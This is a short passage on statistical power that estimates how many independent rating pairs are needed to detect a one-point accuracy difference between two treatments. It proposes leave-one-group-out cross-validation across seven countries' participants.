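A more precise test wouldn't need new ratings. If two treatments differ on 15% of pairs, detecting a one-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability would take about 12,000 independent pairs, over five times the number in this test. The seven countries have roughly 15,000 pairs. A researcher could use them all by dividing each country's participants into seven groups and training seven times, leaving out a different group each time for testing. No country's result would then depend on three or ten people, though very small differences might remain undetectable because pairs from the same person aren't independent.
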